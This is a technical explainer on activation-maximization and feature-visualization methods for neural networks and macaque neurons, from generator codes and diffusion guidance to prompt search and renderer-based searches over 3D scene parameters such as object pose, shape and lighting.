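Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the generator was copying its training images. They compared each synthesized image with the closest training image of the same class, measured both by pixels and by CaffeNet's features at eight layers, and found no sign of copying.

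A fixed generator is useful for following one network through its training, because it can't explain changes in the images. In early snapshots of CaffeNet, the images for the "swimming trunks" output showed people against blue ocean. By around 300,000 training steps, they showed the garment.

The search can also look for a code that activates two units at once. Maximizing the sum of their activations tends to fail because the search raises whichever is easier, so a search for a pepper and a candle might return only the pepper. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the two activations. With this penalty, activating "goldfish" and "brambling" (a small bird) together produced a red brambling, and activating "dining table" and "brambling" produced the bird sitting on a table.

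### A prior over codes

DGN-AM usually returns the same composition from different random starts. For "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, it kept producing a close-up of a single plant against a green background, while real photographs of cardoons are much more varied. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) traced part of the problem to L2 decay, which amounts to a Gaussian prior, a crude description of the codes that real photographs produce.

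Their replacement is a denoising autoencoder, a network R that receives a code with random noise added and learns to recover the original. If the noise has variance σ², then approximately

∂log p(h)/∂h ≈ (R(h) − h) / σ²

where h is the code. The best guess for a noisy code lies towards the region where real codes are common, so the correction R(h) − h points from less likely codes to more likely ones. If real values of some number cluster around 5 and the current value is 6, R might return 5.3, and the correction of −0.7 moves the search back towards the cluster. That is the image-prior term of the three-term update, with codes in place of images:

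hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(c | G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + ε₂ · (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + noise of size ε₃

Nguyen and colleagues set ε₁ to 1 and both ε₂ and ε₃ to 0.00001.

At first this didn't help much. A denoising autoencoder on raw pixels modelled images poorly and moved slowly from one image to another. The version on codes moved faster, but its images had about the same quality and variety as DGN-AM's. The researchers suspected that the autoencoder, seven fully connected layers that compress 4,096 numbers to 500 and expand them back, had learned a poor model of which codes are likely.

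In the next version, the generator turns the code h into an image and CaffeNet's lower layers turn the image back into a code, so the two networks together act as the autoencoder. A code now counts as plausible if it comes back nearly unchanged. This version moved between images substantially faster than DGN-AM and produced better ones. A sweep over noise levels and training losses yielded the best variant. It used one fewer loss, and Nguyen and colleagues call it "noiseless", which suggests that the better prior contributed more than the noise did. Its images of cardoons came closer to the variety of randomly chosen photographs of the plant.

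### Searching without a gradient

Everything above requires a gradient, which a living neuron doesn't provide. An electrode measures the neuron's firing rate for each image shown, but nobody knows the connections that produced it. The search therefore has to proceed by trial and error, which would be hopeless with tens of thousands of raw pixel values. It is more manageable with the generator's code of 4,096 numbers, where nearly every change alters something visible.

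In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to search a generator's codes for images that activated neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of awake macaques. Neurons in this late stage of the visual system respond to complex shapes and objects. The evolved images activated the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did.

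*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes a version of the algorithm with 50 codes in each generation. The program makes an image from each code and records the unit's response. It keeps the five codes with the highest responses and recombines the other 45 for the next generation. Only the response guides the search, so the same procedure works for both neurons and artificial units.

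In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method on artificial units, because the true best photograph is easier to find for them. Each search showed the unit 10,000 images, 20 in each of 500 generations, a number feasible in a monkey experiment. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs reached an activation of 30.67, the best of all 1.4 million reached 40.55, and the evolved image reached 72.42.

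They repeated this on 100 units in each of four layers of several networks. The evolved images tended to activate the unit more than the best photograph in ImageNet did, except in the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Different random starts produced images with different pixels, but the final activation changed by less than 10% on average. When Xiao and Kreiman blended two of these images by averaging their codes, the blend still activated the unit more than most photographs did, but in later layers it activated the unit less than either original. The strong images may therefore form separate groups, or one group with a curved shape in the space of codes.

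### Two generators, one neuron

These searches can only find images that the generator can produce. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested how much this matters by running two searches for the same neuron at the same time. One used DeePSim, the fc6-inverting generator used in DGN-AM and XDream. The other used BigGAN, which was trained to produce photorealistic pictures of objects from a 256-number code.

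BigGAN's images are much closer to ImageNet photographs than DeePSim's, with an FID of 10 compared with 197. But when Wang and Ponce used both to reproduce arbitrary photographs, DeePSim was far more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was. DeePSim's flexibility comes partly from codes outside those used in its training. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* points out that such codes may produce arbitrary images that resemble no particular object, along with a vast number of combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures. Nguyen and colleagues described these images in 2016 as looking almost real, whereas Wang and Ponce treat them as textures.

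They recorded from three visual areas in two macaques, ranging from V1, the first stage in the cortex, to the posterior inferotemporal cortex. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

| Area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

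V1 neurons respond to edges and fine patterns, so BigGAN, which generates images of objects such as animals and vehicles, is poorly suited to finding the images that activate them most strongly. Someone who had used only BigGAN might have concluded that V1 neurons have no clear preferences.

In the inferotemporal cortex, the two searches often ended in very different pictures that excited the neuron about equally. For one recording site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass. Both pictures contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN picture. Someone who saw only that picture could mistake this for a bird neuron. Running two generators with different limits is an easy way to catch such mistakes, because a feature that appears in both pictures is less likely to be an artifact of one generator.

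For artificial units, DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, whether or not the search used gradients, although BigGAN generates more realistic images. This held even in the final layer, whose units represent object classes.

### Adding the unit's gradient to a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it receives photographs mixed with varying amounts of random noise,

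xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

where x₀ is the photograph and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t rises. The model learns to predict the noise in xₜ. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the picture is clean. The predicted noise, with its sign reversed and suitably scaled, approximates the gradient of log p(xₜ). A diffusion model is thus a denoiser used as an image prior, like the autoencoder in Plug and Play Generative Networks, except that it works on images at many noise levels.

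Since the prior arrives as a gradient, the unit's gradient can simply join it. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, do this at every denoising step:

1. Let the diffusion model predict the noise in the current image xₜ.
2. Remove all of the predicted noise at once to get a rough estimate of the finished image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · predicted noise) / √ᾱₜ.
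3. Compute the unit's activation on x̂₀ and its gradient with respect to xₜ, and scale this gradient to length 1.
4. Subtract λ times the gradient from the predicted noise, then take the usual denoising step.

Because the sampler removes the predicted noise, subtracting the gradient from that noise pushes the image towards higher activation. The estimate in step 2 matters because the network under study has only learned from clean images. An earlier approach, classifier guidance, needed a classifier trained on noisy images. For a model of a brain, that would mean showing the animal noisy images and recording its responses again.

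Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested the method, called EGG, on networks that predict the firing of 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. They used two architectures, a "Gaussian" model that reads each neuron's response from a fixed place in the image and an "Attention" model in which that place can move. For 90 neurons, they synthesized images with EGG and with 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on pixels, using a blurred gradient. They gave all the images the same total contrast and, for each method, kept the best of three random starts. They then measured the average activation these images produced in a separately trained set of models.

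| Images made with | Tested on | Gradient ascent | EGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Other Gaussian models | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian model | Attention models | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Other Attention models | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Gaussian models | 4.42 | 5.50 |

All the differences except the first were statistically significant. EGG was also faster, taking 46 seconds per image on average compared with 219.

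The diffusion prior raised activation in models that were not used to make the image, even though a prior might be expected to lower it. The pixel search probably exploited quirks of the models it ran on, and the diffusion model suppressed many of the patterns that depend on such quirks. This is an advantage if the aim is to find images that will activate the neuron itself. However, the activations in the table are still network predictions, and the pixel baseline is fairly basic compared with MACO or VITAL.

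The weight λ sets how strongly the unit's gradient influences the image. In a second experiment on 150 neurons, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 10. Low values gave images close to natural photographs, and higher values raised the predicted responses. The limit on what a diffusion model can produce is therefore gradual, unlike a GAN's range. A diffusion model can produce an image to which it assigns low probability if the unit's gradient is weighted heavily enough. At a low λ, however, it will replace an odd pattern with a more ordinary one, so a unit that prefers something odd will look more conventional than it is.

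Other groups have used guidance for different targets. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) guides a large diffusion model with a network fitted to human brain scans, and synthesizes images for whole brain regions instead of single neurons. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) guide image generation with objectives derived from image classifiers. One objective is the disagreement between two classifiers, and the resulting images reveal the classifiers' systematic mistakes.

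### Searching over prompts

Many diffusion models accept a text prompt, so another option is to search over the prompt. The diffusion model then runs as usual, and the unit influences the image only through the prompt.

*Diffexplainer* (2024) optimizes the vectors that a text encoder uses to represent the words, or pieces of words, in a prompt. It keeps some vectors fixed and adjusts the rest by gradient ascent on the unit's activation. Fixing the words "the shape of", for instance, directs the search towards shapes that activate the unit. Backpropagating through a long denoising process would be slow, so *Diffexplainer* uses a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps. The optimized vectors need not match any real word, so one can't read the prompt and has only the images to look at.

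*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes a sentence with blanks. The search adjusts only a short sequence of vectors placed before the sentence, which influences the words BERT chooses. The image generator Stable Diffusion turns those words into an image, the image goes to the classifier, and the gradient flows back through all three models to the vectors. A mathematical technique called the Gumbel-softmax makes this possible by selecting a single word for each blank while still letting gradients through.

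After this long path, the gradient was too weak for the search to work reliably, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a shortcut. For each blank, the program tracks each word's average score and trains the vectors to make BERT predict the word with the highest average so far. In their ablation, the shortcut raised the mean score of multi-word prompts from 11.83 to 75.43.

The scores come from 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class. They appear to be the number of images, out of 100, that activated the intended class. The classifier relies on core features, which belong to the object, for 15 of the classes and on spurious features, such as a typical background, for the other 15.

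| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| *Diffexplainer* | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

For core features, DEXTER barely improves on typing the class name. Its advantage is in finding spurious features, which the class name doesn't describe. These are more useful to find, since we already expect a tiger classifier to respond to tigers. But the scores for spurious features vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 for DEXTER and 39 for the class name, so the gap of 20 is uncertain with only 15 classes.

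For example, Carnemolla and colleagues visualized the five most active features behind the "dog sled" class of a robust ResNet-50, and none of the visualizations included a sled.

A classifier of blond hair trained on photographs of celebrities does badly on blond men, who are rare in the training data. Carnemolla and colleagues also used DEXTER's words to pick out groups of photographs on which this classifier might fail, then retrained it to improve accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy on that group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.4% for a similar method that finds its words in captions of misclassified photographs. On a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds, DEXTER reached 90.5% and the best competitor 92.4%. The words came from the classifier alone, but sorting the photographs and retraining required data.

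Some images that a diffusion model can draw are hard to specify in a prompt. For example, a unit might respond to a thin line at 30 degrees in the upper left of the image, or to one particular weave of cloth. Few prompts would reliably produce either, so a search over prompts will return the closest image that words can describe. In a study, 100 participants compared the generated images with heat maps of where the classifier's features respond. They preferred DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and *Diffexplainer*, which uses unreadable vectors, for similarity in shape, texture and colour, as one would expect if restricting the prompt to real words loses visual detail. DEXTER's optimization also takes about ten minutes per class, though generating 100 images and a written report afterwards takes about 15 seconds.

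### Units inside the generator

All these methods use a diffusion model to study another network. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, its own units are not studied, and any biases it adds to the images are unwanted. Other researchers study what units inside a diffusion model respond to. The two kinds of research are easy to confuse because both generate images with a diffusion model and researchers in both use the term "feature visualization".

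*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualizes sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This model works on a *latent*, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The search changes the latent by gradient ascent, with random shifts, smoothed gradients and hand-written penalties much like those of pixel methods. Extra penalties keep the latent's values in the range the decoder can handle.

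Unlike a classifier's units, a unit in a diffusion model operates at every denoising step and may play different roles early and late. Szokalski and Modrzejewski identify up to three steps at which a feature is most often active and make a separate picture for each. They can also add the amount of noise the model expects at that step, although this had no consistent benefit.

One feature produced delicate strokes running from top left to bottom right, and its activation reached 10.6, compared with at most 3 to 4 in normal operation. The dataset images that activated it shared no object or texture, only a diagonal composition that would have been hard to spot from those images alone. Another feature produced a human figure at two of its three steps. Single channels of the same layer gave muddled results, such as a mix of eyes, noses, paws and feathers.

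The search only worked from a suitable starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made this image by steering, which means artificially raising the feature while the diffusion model generates a picture. Every search they tried without a steered image ended in high-frequency noise. The visualization should show what activates the feature, but a steered image shows what the feature causes, so starting from one carries some risk of confusing the two. For the human-figure feature, steering mostly gave uniform grey-blue images, so the figure probably came from the search. At that feature's third step, however, the final pictures were plain and resembled the starting image.

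## Searching over the parameters of a 3D scene

The code behind BigGAN's bird on grass is a set of numbers, none of them labeled "the bird's pose" or "the direction of the light". To learn whether the neuron would still fire if the bird turned around, someone would have to find a combination of numbers that turns the bird and changes nothing else. Renderer methods avoid this problem by starting from a physical description of a scene, such as the shape of an object and the positions of the camera and lamp. The search changes this description, and graphics software called a *renderer* turns it into an image.

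The main advantage of this approach is that every image comes from a scene whose contents are known. If moving the lamp 40 degrees to the left lowers a unit's activation from 8 to 3, the lighting is responsible, because nothing else in the scene changed. Photographs seldom allow such a test, since viewpoint, lighting, background and object tend to vary together. Pixel search doesn't allow it either, because turning an object reveals surfaces that a flat picture doesn't contain. One shortcut would be to recover the scene from a finished picture. *Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) tried this with images that diffusion guidance had produced for model neurons, using VGGT, a network that turns pictures into 3D point clouds. The resulting geometry had no meaningful 3D structure.

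### What goes into a render

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, describe a scene with five groups of parameters:

- the mesh V, a list of triangles that together form the object's surface (about 9,900 triangles on average for their objects)
- the texture T, an image wrapped around that surface
- the background image B
- the camera settings C, such as its position and angle of view
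- the lighting L, meaning the direction and strength of the lamps

In the formula that all three families share, the renderer is g, and z is whichever of these parameters the search may change. Often that is only a few of them. To change an object's pose, the program applies the same operation to every vertex v of the mesh:

v′ = (yaw rotation) · (pitch rotation) · (roll rotation) · v + shift

Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. These three angles and the three numbers for the shift specify the whole pose, however many triangles the object has. Six numbers make a much smaller search space than a generator's code or an image's pixels.

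### Why edges block the gradient

Standard graphics software draws a mesh by *rasterization*. For each pixel, it finds which triangle is in front at the pixel's centre and gives the pixel that triangle's colour. Suppose a white triangle lies on a black background with its right edge at horizontal position 10.3, and the nearest pixel is centred at 10.5, so that pixel is black. If the triangle moves right by 0.1, the pixel is still black, so the derivative is zero. If it moves by another 0.2, the pixel jumps to white, and the derivative doesn't exist at the jump. The gradient computed by backpropagation therefore doesn't indicate that moving the triangle further would change the picture.

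One remedy is a renderer without the jump. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) lets every triangle contribute to every pixel with some probability, so the pixel at 10.5 fades from black through grey to white as the triangle approaches. Such a renderer is differentiable, meaning that gradients can flow from the image back to the scene, and the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) uses the term in this sense.

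Physically based renderers, which simulate how light travels through a scene, have the same problem in another form. They compute a pixel's brightness as an average over many light paths. If a white object on a black background covers half of a pixel, the pixel's brightness is 0.5, and moving the object's edge outward by a tenth of a pixel raises it to 0.6. But a tiny movement doesn't change the color at almost any point inside the pixel, so averaging the derivatives at those points gives zero, although the true derivative is 1 per pixel width. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) warns about moving the derivative inside the average in this way when scene parameters control discontinuities such as this edge.

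*MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) writes the correct derivative as the sum of an interior term and a boundary term. The interior term covers smooth changes in material, lighting and shading, and the boundary term covers light paths that the object starts or stops blocking. For shapes, the paper uses a method that estimates the boundary term by sampling near outlines and shadow edges.

The other remedy leaves the renderer alone and measures the slope by *finite differences*. For each scene parameter w, the program renders the scene twice, with w slightly higher and slightly lower:

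∂a/∂w ≈ [a(w + h/2) − a(w − h/2)] / h

Alcorn and colleagues used h = 0.001. They stored each angle as a cosine and a sine, so that 359° and 1° are close together. This gave nine parameters, so each step of the search took 18 renders. That requires little computation, especially since their ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one. But Beilharz and Wallis deform a sphere with 16,000 vertices, each with three coordinates, so the same method would need 96,000 renders per step. Finite differences work well for pose, camera and light, but searching over detailed shapes practically requires a differentiable renderer.

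The gradient can be informative even without a search. *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport* (2026) computes how an image score would change with each parameter of a scene and ranks the parameters by that effect. The scores include average brightness, glare and a neural measure of similarity, and the ranking for the same scene differs substantially between scores. If the score were a unit's activation, the ranking would show which parameters of the scene affect the unit most, though only for small changes to that scene.

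### Posing a school bus

Alcorn and colleagues used a renderer to look for mistakes in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that labels 77.45% of photographs correctly. They chose 30 objects related to traffic, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and 10 were street items, such as a traffic light. In the main experiments, the search could change only the six pose numbers. The background was a plain colour, the average of ImageNet's pixels, so that it gave the classifier no clues.

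They first rendered each object in random poses under three levels of lighting. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in only 3.09% of these images. This number depends heavily on how the poses were sampled. The program chose the object's distance uniformly from a wide range, and the correct answers clustered at the near end, so many of the failures must show a small, distant object. An upside-down bus also counted as much as an upright one. The result therefore describes accuracy across possible poses, and is much weaker evidence of how well the network would label buses photographed on a street.

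A second test depends less on that choice. For each object, they took 100 poses that the classifier got right and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8.02° of pitch, 9.17° of roll or 10.31° of yaw. Shifting the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error.

They then did full activation maximization, picking a wrong class and searching for the pose that maximized its output. The targets for each object were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. Each search started from the best pose found in a short random search and ran for 100 more steps.

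| Search method | Median share of trials that hit the target | Median probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient from the differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Alcorn and colleagues caution that the last row is not directly comparable with the other two. The differentiable renderer produced poorer images, and its gradients were surprisingly noisy. It replaced the jump at each pixel with a linear interpolation, a cruder method than the boundary sampling in later renderers, so the 32% is a poor guide to how well differentiable rendering performs now. Random search did well partly because it had only six parameters to search.

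These searches show less about what a unit responds to than searches over pixels or codes do. A search that varies only the pose of a school bus finds the view of that bus that most activates, say, the "fireboat" output, but a quite different image, perhaps one with a boat in it, would probably activate that output far more. Alcorn and colleagues also maximized only class outputs, not hidden units. Still, random poses of 30 objects produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the top label, 797 of them with a probability above 0.7. An ordinary object at an odd angle can therefore give a class output a misleadingly high value, as static can.

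The errors also carried over to other classifiers. Of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, which is stronger evidence because, with 1,000 labels, the two would hardly ever agree by chance.

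Training AlexNet on misclassified poses of the 30 objects helped it only with those objects. Its error fell to 6.7% on new poses of them but was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes.

### Unusual poses in later models

Inception-v3 is an old network, and some later models do far better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 ImageNet objects upright and rotated. They asked people and models to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

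| Participant | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, on average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The rotated images were harder than average. Ollikka and colleagues included 45 of the 96 because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and networks tend to make the same mistakes. But the five vision networks averaged only 80.0% accuracy on the other 51. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses and Inception-v3 on about 97%, although the two tests used different objects and ranges of poses.

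All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests newer image encoders on a different task, labelling the regions of an image from unfamiliar viewpoints. DINOv3 and CLIP were among those that held up best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse at extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 led overall but was among the weakest at extreme viewpoints for coat racks and guitar stands. Sensitivity to pose varies so much between networks, and between objects for the same network, that we can infer little about one network from a result for another.

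### Shaping an object for a neuron

Elumalai and colleagues search over the shape of the object itself. Their units are model neurons from one of the networks that Pierzchlewicz and colleagues fitted to macaque V4 and used to test Energy Guided Diffusion. The search starts from a flat sheet or a sphere on a grey background, with the camera above it and a lamp near the camera, then deforms the mesh to raise the neuron's predicted response. The surface has no texture, and its colour stays the same.

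If every vertex could move on its own, the mesh would soon crumple. Instead, the program moves control points, each of which pulls the surface around it along. The displacement of a vertex v is

Δv = Σₖ δₖ · exp(−‖v − cₖ‖² / (2σₖ²))

where cₖ is the position of control point k, δₖ is how far and in which direction it moves, and σₖ is how widely its influence spreads. The search adjusts δₖ and σₖ. If a control point with σ = 1 moves by 1, a vertex at distance 1 moves by 0.61 and a vertex at distance 3 by only 0.01. Elumalai and colleagues put a control point at every vertex, so this doesn't reduce the number of things to adjust. It only ensures that neighbouring parts of the surface tend to move together.

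They also subtract four penalties from the response:

- The smoothing penalty measures how far each vertex lies from the average position of its neighbours, which discourages spikes.
- The edge penalty grows when some edges become much longer than others.
- The area penalty does the same for triangles, so that none collapses into a sliver.
- The direction penalty measures how far each edge has turned from its original direction.

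These penalties smooth the surface much as total variation smooths pixels, and the results need the same caution. The penalties may make a surface smoothly rounded even if the unit does not respond to roundness. The direction penalty also favours shapes that still resemble the initial sheet or sphere.

To check the method, Elumalai and colleagues applied it to simulated cells whose preferred input is known to be a *Gabor pattern*, a patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards the edges. A surface without texture can form stripes only through its outline and the shading on its folds, but the search still found striped scenes that produced close to the maximum possible response. One of the simulated cells responds equally well wherever the stripes fall within the patch, and for this cell different starting points produced stripes in different positions.

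For the V4 model neurons, the 3D objects looked much like the images from Energy Guided Diffusion but activated the neurons less. Elumalai and colleagues attribute this to the missing texture, since V4 neurons appear to encode both texture and shape. That is plausible, but the penalties and the fixed lamp also limit what the search can produce, and the researchers ran no test to separate these causes. They also hand-picked neurons whose diffusion-guided image already looked like a geometric shape, so the results don't show how many V4 neurons the method would work for.

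The advantage of a 3D object over a flat image is that it can be rotated and relit after the search. Elumalai and colleagues did this for one neuron, unit 521, varying either the pose or the lighting while keeping everything else fixed. The neuron still responded after moderate rotations, and it responded most strongly when the light was near the front, towards the upper right. The object's curve remained visible under almost every lighting direction, but only some of the resulting shadings activated the neuron. Someone who saw only the single best image might have concluded that the neuron detects a curve and missed the role of the shading.

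However, the preference for frontal light comes partly from the search itself. The lamp stayed near the camera during the search, so the object's shape is adapted to light from the front, and moving the lamp away would probably lower the response of many neurons. This explains the shift towards the upper right less easily. Both sweeps also used only one object and one neuron, and a network predicted the responses.

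### Matching a scene instead of maximizing a unit

A renderer can also help find changes to a scene that leave a network's activations almost the same. Beilharz and Wallis look for pairs of scenes that differ physically but produce matching activations, which they call *model metamers*. For shapes, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Render a target object, such as a dragon, from up to 25 directions and record the network's activations.
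2. Replace the dragon with a sphere, and render that from the same directions.
3. Measure how far the sphere's activations are from the dragon's.
4. Backpropagate this difference through the network and the renderer to the vertices, and move them to reduce it, leaving the material and lighting unchanged.
5. Repeat from step 3 with new renders.

If the search ends in another dragon, the activations contain enough information to specify the shape. If it ends in a different shape with the same activations, the network doesn't distinguish the two. Pixel searches of this type often produce images that look like noise, whereas this search always produces an object that one can inspect from any side.

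The activations never match exactly, so Beilharz and Wallis set a threshold. They run the same search with the target's pixels as the goal and measure how similar the activations become. The result of a search on activations counts as a metamer if it reaches at least that similarity. For materials, where the search adjusts properties such as roughness and metallic sheen, 20 of the 24 listed combinations of material and network met the threshold. For shapes, only 15 of 71 did. A material has fewer parameters, and changing it affects the whole surface, so the search is less likely to get stuck.

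In the most striking result, the search for a dragon with ResNet-50 ended in a spiky blob that people would not call a dragon, although its activations were close to the dragon's. Beilharz and Wallis conclude that ResNet-50 treats a very wide range of shapes as alike. How convincing this is depends on how similar unrelated objects are for the same network, because some networks give high similarity values for nearly everything. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, for example, reached at least 0.998 for all four materials, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Beilharz and Wallis made a comparison with 1,000 random objects, but the example they show is for LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, where unrelated objects scored clearly lower.

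The comparison uses many activations at once, such as the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's last layer before the class outputs. Matching a single unit's activation would be much easier, but we would learn less from it, since many different scenes could produce the same number.

### Varying the scene without a search

A renderer's control over the scene is useful even without optimization. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes and built software that renders them with nine adjustable factors. Four describe the camera (horizontal angle, elevation, distance and roll), three the lamp (two angles and its power) and two the background (hue and saturation).

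They tested 20 classifiers on objects from 100 of the classes. For each object, they rendered 5,000 images with settings spread over all nine ranges. For each image, they computed the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. They then fitted a regression to predict the margin from the nine factors.

Camera distance had the largest effect on average, with the margin shrinking as the camera moved away. Elevation mattered most when the camera looked from far above or below. These two factors were among the three strongest for every classifier, while lighting had less influence. Like Alcorn's 3.09%, this ranking depends on the ranges over which the factors varied. The regression measures each factor in units of its own spread, so distance, which varied from 1 to 8, would have looked less important with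 a narrower range.

Comparing classifiers avoids much of this problem, since they all received the same images. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet are about equally accurate, both on ImageNet and on these renders, but background saturation and lamp power affect them to markedly different degrees. None of the classifiers is newer than 2022. Galella and colleagues point out that the same regression could use activations inside the network instead of the margin. For a hidden unit, that would extend the pose and lighting sweeps of unit 521 to nine factors and their interactions.

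They used a search to check their 3D models. Their renderer, Blender, is not differentiable, so they used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. The search renders a batch of random scenes, ranks them by the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and draws the next batch from around the best ones. A vision transformer recognized 2,605 of the 2,618 objects in at least one scene, usually within a few batches, and even AlexNet recognized 2,581. These two classifiers and a ResNet-50 had only five failures in common, mostly long objects, such as a bullet train, that took up few pixels. The transformer recognized all five once the camera could move closer. So a classifier can fail on most random views of an object and still recognize it in some view that a search finds easily.

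Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tests whether vision models encode the direction from which a camera views a scene. Objects normally move across the image when the camera moves, so a model could appear to encode direction when it only encodes where things are in the picture. Ding uses a renderer to control for this, which would be very hard to do with photographs. The scenes contain a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves around them, the renderer adjusts the camera's orientation and focal length to keep the centres of both spheres on the same two pixels. Only perspective, shading, shadows and the appearance of the floor change.

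Ding then fitted a linear map from the hidden features of eight pretrained models to the viewing direction. At camera positions similar to those used for fitting, the average error was between 2° and 7°. A small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did equally well, so this result alone shows little. At positions well outside that range, the small network's error rose to 63°, compared with 90° for guessing. The error stayed between 6° and about 8° for seven of the eight models and was 22° for Stable Diffusion 3. The models' features therefore contain more information than those measurements, at least in the eight scenes that Ding kept for testing.

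Visualizing individual units could easily miss this kind of information, because it is spread over many of them. In the diffusion model PixArt-α, viewing direction shows up mainly in the difference between the features at the two spheres. Two directions in feature space explain 71% of how this difference changes as the camera moves, but only 5% of how the features at either sphere alone change. Ding also found that editing these features to rotate the view by 90° or 180° moved it by at most 7° and changed the spheres' material and shadows instead.

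### Somebody has to choose the objects

Ding repeated the test with scanned household objects and a realistic background. Each pair of objects still had its own simple pattern, but the pattern shared by all the sphere scenes was gone. A result about two spheres on a checkered floor may therefore not apply to other scenes, even if the experiment was well controlled.

The main drawback of the renderer approach is that someone has to supply the 3D models, and the available ones are not a fair sample of the world. The collection by Galella and colleagues covers more than 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals. It includes five of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds. An ImageNet classifier probably has many hidden units for fur, ears and snouts, and a search over this collection would reveal little about them. The software also can't yet change textures,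 put one object in front of another or add surroundings.

Letting the search deform the object allows it to reach more shapes, but not all of them. The method of Elumalai and colleagues moves the vertices of a mesh without changing which ones are connected, so it cannot turn a sphere into a ring. When they tested whether the deformation could reproduce a teapot, which has a handle, they started from a torus.

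So if no scene activates a unit strongly, the unit may not respond to this kind of object, or it may respond to a texture or shape that the renderer can't produce. BigGAN failed on all ten V1 neurons because it couldn't produce the images they respond to, as tests with a second generator showed. Researchers can check a renderer for the same problem by comparing the unit's highest activation over rendered scenes with its activation on photographs or on images from a less restricted search, as Elumalai and colleagues did with diffusion-guided images.

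### Renders and photographs

Even a well-chosen object may look slightly unrealistic when rendered, for example because the lighting is too even or the surface is too clean. If a network is sensitive to such differences, a search over scenes shows how it responds to computer graphics, which may differ from how it responds to photographs.

Alcorn and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they bought about 100 3D models and rendered each from 36 common views, at three distances and twelve angles. For the 30 best objects, Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these renders correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. Second, they made 116 pairs of a real photograph and a matching render. To make each render, they removed the object from the photograph, filled in the background and placed the 3D model there in the same pose. They could spot differences when they compared the two images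 side by side, but they judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs if shown alone.

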